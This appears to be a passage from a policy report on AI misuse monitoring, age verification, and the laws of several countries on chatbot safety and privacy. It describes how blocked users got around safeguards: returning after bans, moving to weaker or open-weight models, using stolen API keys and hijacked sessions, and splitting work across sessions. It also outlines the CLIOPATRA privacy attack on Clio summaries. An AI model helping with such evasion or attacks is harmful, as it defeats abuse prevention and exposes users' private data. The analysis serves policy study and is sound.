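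The companies' totals don't include what happened after a company acted, which is needed to estimate the harm prevented. A company could, for example, compare the number of victims a scam had before and after a ban, or record what investigators found when they followed up a referral.

### Looking for a hundred attackers among a billion users

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people when real cases are very rare. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that 100 of a service's billion users are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then confirm 80% of the real cases it flagged and clear 99% of the false ones.

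| Stage | People planning an attack | Harmless people | Chance that a person at this stage is planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | Almost 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Left after human review | 72 | About 10,000 | 1 in 140 |

A user flagged by the two stages is about 70,000 times more likely to be an attacker than one picked at random. But the stages miss 28 of the 100 attackers and leave about 140 people under suspicion for every real case. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people.

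Some assumptions affect the result much more than others. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Real cases left after review | Harmless people left after review | Share who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| The classifier catches every attacker | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of users | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
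| Reviewers clear only 90% of false flags | 72 | 100,000 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 users are planning an attack | 7,200 | 10,000 | 42% |

Making a classifier catch every attacker would barely improve the odds that a person it flags is an attacker. Those odds depend mainly on how rare attackers are and how many harmless people each stage wrongly flags. Monitoring therefore works much better against common misuse, such as fraud, than against mass murder, even if the software detects both equally accurately. For the same reason, almost all of Persona's watchlist matches are false.

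The illustration probably understates false flags. It assumes the classifier wrongly flags one user in a thousand, but classifiers score messages or conversations, and each person sends many. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, a person who sent 1,000 harmless messages in a year would have about a 1% chance of being flagged at least once. About ten million out of a billion such users would be wrongly flagged that year.

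The assumption that reviewers clear 99% of false flags may also be generous. They can do so only if they notice something the software missed. A crime novelist's questions might alarm both the software and the reviewers, in which case human review adds little. Reviewers can also dismiss a real threat. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the account, but the company did not refer it to the police.

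Monitoring can be worthwhile even when few of the flagged cases are real. If the company only refuses a request or looks at an account more closely, stopping 72 attacks might justify inconveniencing 10,000 people. Sending the police to 10,000 homes would be much harder to justify, and the police could not investigate them all properly. OpenAI referred just over 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026, so its final threshold must exclude nearly everyone its software flags. A stricter threshold spares more innocent people but also misses more real cases.

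### How accurate are age checks?

A smaller share of the people flagged by age checks are false alarms, because children are far more common than people planning attacks. Suppose that a tenth of a service's 100 million users are under 18, and that its software classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults correctly. It would put nine million children and nine million adults in the restricted version. Half of the people restricted would therefore be children, whereas only one in 11,000 people flagged for planning an attack is planning one. But the misclassified adults would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age, and a million children would keep the adult version.

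OpenAI did not publish an error rate for its age prediction when it announced the system. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many teenagers it misses or how many adults it restricts.

More evidence exists on software that estimates age from a face. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs on millions of government photographs. On visa photographs, the best program's estimates were wrong by an average of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best program in NIST's 2014 test. NIST accepts new software for testing, so current programs may do better.

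The table shows what an average error of 3.1 years would mean at different ages if the errors followed a bell curve and were as likely to be too high as too low. The figures are calculated from that average and are not NIST's own results for each age.

| True age | Chance of looking 18 or over to the software | Chance of looking 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
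| 30 | Almost 100% | 90% |

If a service used a face scan to admit everyone who appeared to be 18 or older, it would admit two in five 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 would stop nearly all of them, but it would also make 94% of 19-year-olds show stronger proof, usually a document. The accuracy of the scan therefore determines how many young adults also have to show ID.

NIST also found that error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's, and that they varied with image quality, age and region of birth. If a program overestimated one group's ages by just two years, it would treat that group's 17-year-olds like the 19-year-olds in the table, and three times as many of them would pass a check set at 25. Underestimating the group's ages would force more of its adults to show documents.

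A correct age estimate protects a teenager only if the restricted version of the AI system is safer for them and they don't move to a service with fewer safeguards.

### Where do blocked users go?

When a provider blocks someone, the harm may move elsewhere. The 2026 reports by OpenAI and Anthropic include several cases where the companies could see at least part of what users did instead.

| User | What stood in their way | What they did instead |
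|---|---|---|
| Operator of the virologists' platform | Anthropic blocked requests and banned the accounts | Returned within days and sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models |
| Bird flu researcher | Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models | Used some of its weakest models |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable | Switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model |
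| Missile developers in Yemen | Anthropic banned the accounts | Had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |

These examples probably make displacement look more common than it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and someone who gives up after a refusal wouldn't be among them. Displacement can also leave a user with less help. Anthropic estimates that its weaker models gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, and substantially less than a stronger model would have.

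Users who lose access to one leading company's models can try another's. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Zhipu's staff chose their next targets because they thought those targets had weaker safeguards. One company's strict monitoring may therefore achieve little if a rival offers a similar model with looser controls.

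Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish them for people to run on their own computers, where no provider can read the conversations or ban anyone. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement described propaganda campaigns that relied on such models. A Chinese military researcher ran a model on an internal network while using Claude to build software for choosing radar and air-defence targets.

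Even so, many sophisticated users have not left the monitored services. The Chinese groups that wrote about data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT despite having domestic alternatives, and OpenAI could not establish why. Alibaba's campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, despite the bans. The best monitored models must still offer something that these users can't easily get elsewhere. The safety gained by blocking someone depends on the gap between the model they lose and the best one they can still use, so blocking will provide less safety if open-weight models catch up.

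People can also stay on a monitored service by using someone else's account. A hacker who attacked European political parties in 2026 worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a developer's software access to a model. In such an attack, the keys' owner pays for the usage, and the activity appears under the owner's name. In another case, criminals took over online sessions after their victims had completed real identity checks. A passport on file doesn't prove that its owner is the person typing, and it may direct suspicion at the victim.

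A similar problem can arise at home without any technical skill. A teenager can use a parent's ChatGPT account, and if the parent has verified their own age, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on that account, which makes the teenager harder to detect.

Moving to another provider doesn't always avoid monitoring either. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, so they had no reason to read Anthropic's privacy policy. Anthropic's investigation revealed the contents of some of their requests, including passwords and internal code from major Chinese companies.

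### Casual misuse and determined attackers

Monitoring is most likely to stop people who don't try to hide. Anthropic notes that openly stating a harmful aim often suggests that someone is not very sophisticated. The Florida analyst whom OpenAI reported to the FBI is one example. A refusal or a ban may also be enough to stop someone who acts on impulse and has no other plan. An age check can stop a child who would type a false birthday but wouldn't bother to borrow an adult's ID.

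Determined attackers can divide up their requests, invent harmless explanations and replace their accounts, so monitoring may be more useful for learning what they are doing than for stopping them. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that described an effort by at least hundreds of staff, using thousands of fake accounts, to silence critics. OpenAI then found public activity that matched some of the tactics. Banning one account could not end an operation of that size, but publishing the details could help other companies recognise it and warn the people it targeted.

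Gathering such intelligence also means reading about a lot of lawful work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search targeted users whom Anthropic already had some reason to examine.

Some people fall between impulsive users and state agencies: they are determined but not very skilled. AI may increase the danger from this group most, because it can supply expertise that they would otherwise have to learn or hire. Anthropic reports that individuals now run hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These people depend heavily on a capable model, so banning them could prevent more harm than banning a government agency with its own engineers. But the hacker who attacked the European parties belonged to this group,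 and stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, before Anthropic disrupted the campaign.

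## What do laws require, and where do they conflict?

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators announced that OpenAI had broken privacy law by collecting too much personal information to train early versions of ChatGPT. Five weeks later, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to respond to suicidal and violent users and to keep records showing that they comply. OpenAI could obey both, since the regulators' finding was about training data and the bill is about safety. But the finding pushes the company to know less about people, while the bill pushes it to know more. Companies in Europe, Britain, Australia and the US face similar pressures.

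### Laws that push companies to know more

The table lists the main laws and bills on this side.

| Law or bill | Main duties for chatbots | Age checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Interrupt conversations about suicide or serious violence; publish a safety plan | For services that give access to pornographic images | Before a House of Commons committee |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Reduce illegal content; protect children | For services that publish pornography | In force, but covers only some chatbots |
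| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; have a suicide protocol; protect known minors | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, AB 1043 | Request an age signal from the user's device and act on it | Age entered when someone sets up the device | Enacted in 2025 to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| US, GUARD Act | Keep minors away from AI companions | For every user | Introduced in October 2025; lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027 |
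| Australia, industry codes | Keep children away from pornographic, self-harm and very violent material | For services at high risk of producing it | In force for AI companions since 9 March 2026 |

#### Canada's Bill C-34

Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), covers chatbots that people can use to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy, even if the developer built them for another purpose. The bill would therefore probably cover ChatGPT and Claude once regulations set the minimum number of users.

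If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and then direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content, pose as humans or licensed professionals, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people.

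Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to report threats to the police. Each company would have to give the new regulator a safety plan that states its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications it has made, and which agencies received them. OpenAI has so far published only a total number of notifications. Companies would also publish their plans, leaving out anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

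The regulator would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. OpenAI's own policy requires the risk to be imminent, but the guidelines would not, so they could encourage more referrals without compelling any.

Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that a company cannot find every such conversation without scrutinising all conversations. Section 12 of the bill frees companies from any duty to search for "harmful content", but the definition of that term does not include a user's admission of suicidal feelings. Hannaford is therefore probably right that companies would have to scan every conversation.

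But scanning doesn't have to create a new record. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and it could interrupt the user and show a helpline without storing a flag or alerting an employee. Section 25 may be a bigger threat to privacy because it requires companies to keep all records "necessary to determine whether the operator is complying" with the law, unless regulations narrow the duty. A company might keep users' conversations to prove it interrupted the right ones.

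The bill's best-known rule, a minimum age of 16, applies to social media accounts, not chatbots. A chatbot company would need age checks if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that its service gave access to pornography. The bill defines pornography as visual, so this rule would not cover a chatbot that writes erotic stories but produces no images. All regulated services would also have to add child-protection features that later regulations will specify. If those features apply only to children, companies will need a way to tell who is a child.

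A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties, with penalties of up to the greater of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Courts could impose larger fines for the most serious offences. The commission would have to consider privacy when making rules. Under a planned privacy law, it would also become the data protection regulator, according to *"Online Harms" is back* (2026), a lawyer's summary of the bill. One body could then decide both how much a company must know about its users for safety and how much privacy law lets it know. This might prevent contradictory orders, but there would no longer be a separate federal privacy regulator.

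By 5 December 2026, the committee examining the bill had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, but the bill still needs a final vote in the House of Commons and Senate approval.

#### The gap in Britain's law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025 and its age-assurance duties since July 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament.

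The act can cover a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content, but not a standalone chatbot that does neither. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives this as an example of the gap ministers want to close.

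The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives UK ministers the power to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots. On 8 December, the government opened a consultation, running until 26 January 2027, on how to use this power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how to extend the law, not whether to. Companies would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine those that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

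The announcement concerns illegal content and does not propose making every chatbot user prove their age. Its effect on privacy will depend on which steps count as reasonable. A company could make its model refuse more requests, which requires no new data, or keep and review more conversations.

#### California, Congress and Australia

California's SB 243 gives operators of companion chatbots extra duties towards users they know to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. It doesn't require operators to find out who is a minor. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information.

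SB 243 does not require companies to find out whether their users are minors, but AB 1043 will give them some of that information. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age or date of birth, and the operating system sends apps a signal showing which of four age brackets the user is in. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. The signal for a 14-year-old ChatGPT user could therefore trigger SB 243's duties towards minors, if SB 243 covers ChatGPT. Nobody has to show an identity document, but people can also enter a false age.

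The GUARD Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. As introduced, it would make chatbot companies verify the age of every user, including existing account holders, and would not accept a typed date of birth as proof. An adult might have to provide an ID or a face scan before getting help with a spreadsheet. The bill would also ban AI companions for minors.

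Australia's industry codes require a service that could give children sexual or self-harm material to assess that risk and use suitable safeguards, including age assurance where the risk is high. A separate law has banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, but it does not cover standalone chatbots. Platforms under that ban may accept government ID as proof of age, but they must also offer a reasonable alternative.

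### Laws that push companies to know less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to nearly everything a company does with data about identifiable people. It makes data minimisation a legal duty and adds two other principles that directly affect safety measures. Purpose limitation means a company must state why it collects data and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Storage limitation means it may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

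These principles do not forbid misuse monitoring. A company can argue that preventing abuse is a legitimate interest, but it has to show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh that interest. Anthropic's practice of keeping safety scores for up to seven years, for example, would need a reason that holds for the whole seven years. The regulation sets no maximum retention period, so companies and regulators have to argue over each case.

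Biometric data has special protection when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. A company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to match a selfie to a passport. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the person has no other way to keep their account. The special rule may not apply to software that only estimates age from a face and cannot identify anyone, but the image is still personal data.

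The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a statement on age assurance in February 2025. The Board accepts that some services need to check ages, but wants them to show that the check is proportionate to the risk and that no less intrusive method would work. The check should not give companies a new way to identify, locate, profile or track people. If a service needs to know only whether a user is over 18, it should learn only that. The EU's own age-verification app is meant to work this way.

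This position is hard to reconcile with a rule that every chatbot user must show ID. It also raises questions about behavioural prediction, which is a form of profiling.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower than the GDPR but easier for individuals to enforce. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must explain the purpose and retention period in writing and get a written release. It must destroy the scan once it has achieved the purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without waiting for a regulator.

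The three-year limit may explain the similar wording in Persona's terms. But three years is the maximum under Illinois law, and a company that finishes with a face template in a minute cannot use that maximum to justify keeping it.

#### Regulators' decisions on AI companies

In the Canadian case, the regulators examined the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They found that OpenAI had collected data about people's health, political views and children without adequate safeguards or valid consent. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, according to the OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

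The four regulators reached different conclusions from the same facts. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because of the changes OpenAI had made or promised. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators considered it unresolved because their laws require consent that OpenAI cannot obtain from everyone whose data it took from public websites. Quebec's regulator agreed with them on consent but considered some other issues conditionally resolved.

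The decision did not assess misuse monitoring, but some of its remedies affect that monitoring. OpenAI has adopted formal retention schedules for personal information. It also promised that, before people using ChatGPT on the web without signing in type their first message, it will warn them that it may review their chats. A warning at that point is more useful than one on a help page.

A company cannot assume that collecting nothing about users' ages is the safest course under privacy law. European law also protects children's data, and a company that doesn't know which users are children may fail to protect it. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, both because of how OpenAI handled personal data and because it did not check whether users were old enough. The authority required OpenAI to introduce age checks. In 2025, it fined Luka, the maker of the companion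 chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking effective age checks even though the company said it excluded minors.

### Proving an age check without keeping the passport

Suppose a 19-year-old uses a passport and a selfie to unlock the adult version of a chatbot in March. In September, a regulator asks the company to prove that it checks ages properly. The best evidence for this user would be the passport photo and the selfie, but privacy law may have required the company to delete both.

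The company could instead keep a short entry, such as "over 18, passport and selfie, passed on 3 March". It could also keep evidence about the whole system, including its error rates in tests, the contract with the identity-checking firm and proof that deletion works. The table shows how each law would probably treat the problem.

| Law or bill | Evidence the company needs | Treatment of the document and face data | Likely solution |
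|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Records needed to judge compliance | Destroy once the check is complete | Keep the result and tests of the system |
| EU, GDPR | Proof that it follows the data protection principles | Keep no longer than necessary | Keep the result, method and date for a limited time |
| UK, Online Safety Act and UK GDPR | For pornography publishers, a written record of the methods used and how they considered privacy | Keep no longer than necessary | Describe and test the method |
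| Illinois biometric law | The user's written release | Destroy the face template when the purpose is met, within three years at most | Keep the release and the result |
| Australia, industry codes and Privacy Act | Evidence that its safeguards are appropriate | Destroy or de-identify when no longer needed | Keep the result and tests of the system |
| California, AB 1043 | Evidence that the app requested and used the signal | The law requires no document | Keep the age bracket |
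| US, GUARD Act as introduced | Evidence that it verified each user | Keep no longer than reasonably necessary to verify age or comply with the act | Unclear; a company might claim it needs the document |

Two sections of Bill C-34 conflict. Section 25 requires companies to keep the records needed to judge their compliance, while section 22 accepts an age check only if the company destroys the personal information collected for it once the check is complete. The most sensible reading is that the specific rule on destruction limits the general rule on records. Otherwise, a company would have to keep passport photos as evidence of compliance even though section 22 requires it to destroy them. Regulations could remove the doubt by listing which records companies must keep.

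The same rule might force changes at OpenAI if it applied to ChatGPT. Persona can hold the ID or selfie for up to seven days, which may be too long if the check takes only minutes. OpenAI could keep the fact that a user is over 18, but it would apparently have to destroy any date of birth it received from Persona.

The bill's deletion rule largely does not cover behavioural prediction. It requires companies to destroy information "collected for age-verification or age-estimation purposes", which arguably excludes a chat history that a company collected to provide the service and later used to guess the user's age. The rule would therefore protect a passport image much better than years of conversation from which software might infer the user's age.

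Illinois's law excludes ordinary photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, so it could require a company to destroy a face template without requiring it to delete the passport photo used to make the template. A company that serves both Illinois and the EU would still need a GDPR justification for keeping its European users' photos. The simplest policy for a company in several markets is to follow the strictest deletion rule everywhere.

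If a company keeps only the result of an age check, nobody can re-examine a passport that may have been forged, and the record will still show that the user passed. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing the system with volunteers of known ages, which measures its accuracy without storing customers' documents. This would not settle a dispute about one account. The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for a legal claim, so it could hold the evidence in that case for longer without keeping everyone else's.

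### The argument over mandatory age checks

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the measures in Bill C-34 a "basic expectation" of parents, as quoted in CFJC Today's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). Ministers argue that voluntary action has failed and that parents should not have to sue a company after it has harmed their child. Britain's online safety minister, Ian Murray, points out that a chatbot talks to a child in private, where parents cannot see the conversation.

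Some supporters want stricter rules. *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reports that young people were among those asking the government to strengthen the bill. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

Opponents disagree about which age checks are acceptable. Hannaford accepts them for pornography sites as a targeted measure, but rejects the under-16 social media ban because it would affect every adult user. He argues that compelling people to hand over ID or face scans is an unreasonable search under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Supreme Court cases he cites concern police and state access to information, so a court would first have to decide whether they apply to checks that the law requires private companies to run.

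Hannaford also expects an effective ban to make nearly all Canadians prove their identity. MediaPolicy.ca predicts that platforms would approve most adults based on their search and posting history, and ask only people who seem close to 16 for an ID or a face scan. This is plausible because the bill allows age estimation, but platforms would still have to analyse everyone's activity.

In Australia, platforms removed 4.7 million accounts after the social media ban began. The share of under-16s using social media fell only from 85.9% to 81.5% by the three-month follow-up, according to official figures that Hannaford cites. These figures are a poor guide to what age checks would do on a chatbot, because children can watch some social media without an account and the figures cover only the law's first months. Still, such a small fall makes it harder to justify checking everyone's age by pointing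 only to the law's aims.

In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler sets out the position of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group that supports much of the bill. The group wants Parliament to drop the age limits and impose a stronger duty of care towards young people. If the limits stay, it wants the Privacy Commissioner to approve each age-checking method. OpenMedia also wants companies to be required to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and free expression. In *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, LeBrun (2026) reports that advocacy groups warn of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities.

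In the US, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the GUARD Act. It argues that the required age checks would prevent adults from using ordinary chatbots anonymously and create stores of sensitive data that thieves could target. The breaches at Discord's support system and IDScan show that the second concern is realistic. Supporters of the bill, including parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths, reply that asking users to type in a birthday does not keep children out.

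Geist's (2026) main complaint about the Canadian bill, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, is that it bans first and exempts later. A social media service can gain an exemption from the under-16 rule by showing that it protects children well, but only the new commission can grant one. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Millions of people might therefore prove their age to a service that later turns out not to need the information.

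Emily Laidlaw, who supports regulation, advised the committee to delay the ban until the commission can assess services' safety plans. This would avoid many unnecessary checks without abandoning the age limit. Geist, whose objections go further, also criticises the government for putting so many different schemes into one bill. He reports that officials say separate "lawful access" rules, on the authorities' access to data, could apply to AI services.

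Technology companies tend to favour age checks that someone else has to run. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported California's AB 1043, which leaves the first step to the operating system, although Google makes an operating system and so accepted some of the work itself. Apple objected to a Texas law requiring app stores to verify ages, saying that people would have to hand over sensitive information even to download a weather app. Apple has a commercial reason to avoid the job, but its objection is sound, because an app store check also affects people who never open a chatbot. However, one app store check could replace dozens of checks by individual apps.

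### What companies do without a legal duty

Companies sometimes present a safety measure as a legal obligation when the law requires only part of it. OpenAI, for instance, must report apparent child sexual abuse material, but the law does not require it to search for any, so its hash matching is voluntary. Similarly, US sanctions law forbids companies to do business with listed people but does not require them to check every user's name against a watchlist, which they do because a mistake could be expensive.

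No general US law required OpenAI to refer violent conversations to the police, or to predict the ages of adult ChatGPT users when it began doing so in January 2026. Anthropic chose to make Claude an adults-only service, to ask some users for passports and to keep safety scores for years. These choices were not entirely free, since OpenAI announced its age checks while families were suing it, and loosened its referral criteria before Canadian ministers could legislate. But a company that adopts a measure voluntarily can also narrow it, and users can reasonably ask it to justify the details.

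Bill C-34 would turn some of these choices into legal duties. It would require OpenAI to interrupt violent conversations, which the company already plans to do in some cases, and to tell the regulator which police forces it contacted. The bill's current text would not require Anthropic to ask a Claude user for a passport because a classifier had flagged their account.

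## Can the same protection be had with less data?

There is often a less intrusive way to carry out a safety measure, whether the measure is voluntary or required by law. Each alternative still reveals some information and requires users to trust someone, though not always the AI company.

### Checking messages without storing them

The simplest alternative is to check each message and then discard it. A classifier scores the user's message and the model's answer while both are still in memory. If the score is low, the company keeps nothing. If it is high, the company can block the reply and keep the exchange for review. Some of OpenAI's business customers already have an arrangement much like this, called zero data retention.

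If a classifier wrongly flags one user in a thousand, a service that stores only flagged chats keeps no safety record of the other 999. Those users still have to trust the company to delete their messages. Users of consumer chatbots would gain less, because these services already store conversations so that users can return to them. To give users the full benefit, the company would also have to keep the chat history on the user's device or encrypt it with a key that only the user holds.

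This method can miss misuse spread over many messages. A company could catch some of it by keeping numbers instead of text. Someone who sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request will probably get many scores just below the threshold. A count of these near misses would reveal the attempt, even if the company deleted the count after a few days. But a count might not have exposed the group in Yemen that split its work on missile software across sessions, because many of the separate tasks could have looked like ordinary programming.

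### Studying conversations in groups

A company can also analyse thousands of conversations together and show its staff only the patterns. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
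2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries, and the system removes any that contain private information.

An analyst using Clio might learn that many people want help with their CVs, but would not see anyone's CV. Clio is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, and fairly accurate. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

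Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic used the system to analyse 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules, which would be roughly five in 250,000. The company could therefore estimate how common the problem was without staff reading the chats.

However, when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used this version to find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. Clio can measure misuse with its privacy protections in place, but the version used to catch people is another form of monitoring. Neither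 version helps much against a lone attacker, because Clio finds only patterns shared by many conversations.

Clio can also help harmless users by showing where classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Fixing such errors reduces the number of flags, so fewer chats are stored and reviewed by people.

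#### Can someone still learn a user's secrets?

Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The best-known guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply to written summaries, so they relied on tests instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

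In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude conversations, but gave them only the grouped results. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the Imperial researchers identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

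Hiding small groups doesn't always work, because people can sometimes calculate what is missing. Suppose a study sorts 100 conversations by whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high, and reports 70% as low and 29% as medium. The remaining conversation must be high, even if the system has suppressed that category.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more aggressive attack, tested on the researchers' own copy of Clio. In the test, the attacker could add conversations to the sample and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack revealed the target's medical history in up to 65% of the invented medical chats, and its confident answers were almost always right. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

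Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or dates, and enough of them would have to end up in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance, and that planting millions of conversations is realistic. Alibaba's copying campaign of 151 million exchanges supports the second point. But Annamalai and colleagues' attack exposed fewer chats on average in samples of 100,000 than in smaller ones, and each of Anthropic's outside studies used about 250,000. The risk to an ordinary user therefore seems small. It is greater for someone with a determined and well-funded enemy, and the Imperial test offers that person little reassurance because its researchers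 worked from finished summaries.

### Processing conversations in sealed hardware

A company can promise not to read conversations, or it can use hardware designed to stop it from reading them. The hardware approach, called confidential computing, uses chips that encrypt a program's memory to keep even the machine's owner from reading it. Before sending a message, the user's device asks the chip to prove which program it is running. The chip computes a code from the program, signs it with a key the manufacturer built in, and returns it. If the code matches that of a version outsiders have inspected, the device encrypts the message so that only that program can open it.

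The operator can still see which account sent a message, when, and roughly how long it was. It also receives whatever the program sends out, so the hardware would protect nobody if the program forwarded every chat to staff. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who inspect the program, who have to check every update. Researchers have broken the protection on some chips by tampering with the machine, and the operator has physical access to its own machines.

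Consumer services already use sealed processing. Christakis notes that Apple has handled some AI requests this way since 2024 and WhatsApp since 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began testing its own version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Apple and WhatsApp show that sealed processing can work at large scale, but not that it can catch the kinds of misuse that worry the makers of the most capable models.

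Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building sealed systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these systems can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Appeals are a problem because nobody at the company can read the conversation that led to a ban.

### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Christakis wants ordinary users to have similar protection for their most sensitive conversations. His proposal, Sealed Mode, would let a person with a medical question open a separate part of the chatbot with a label such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". The provider would not train on these chats, use them for advertising or pick them at random for quality checks. It would encrypt them, using sealed hardware where feasible, and delete them quickly.

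Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile of the user's medicines, allergies and conditions, with their permission, so that the chatbot could give safer answers. The user could view or delete the profile, and the rest of the service could not use it. Christakis found no existing consumer feature that does all this.

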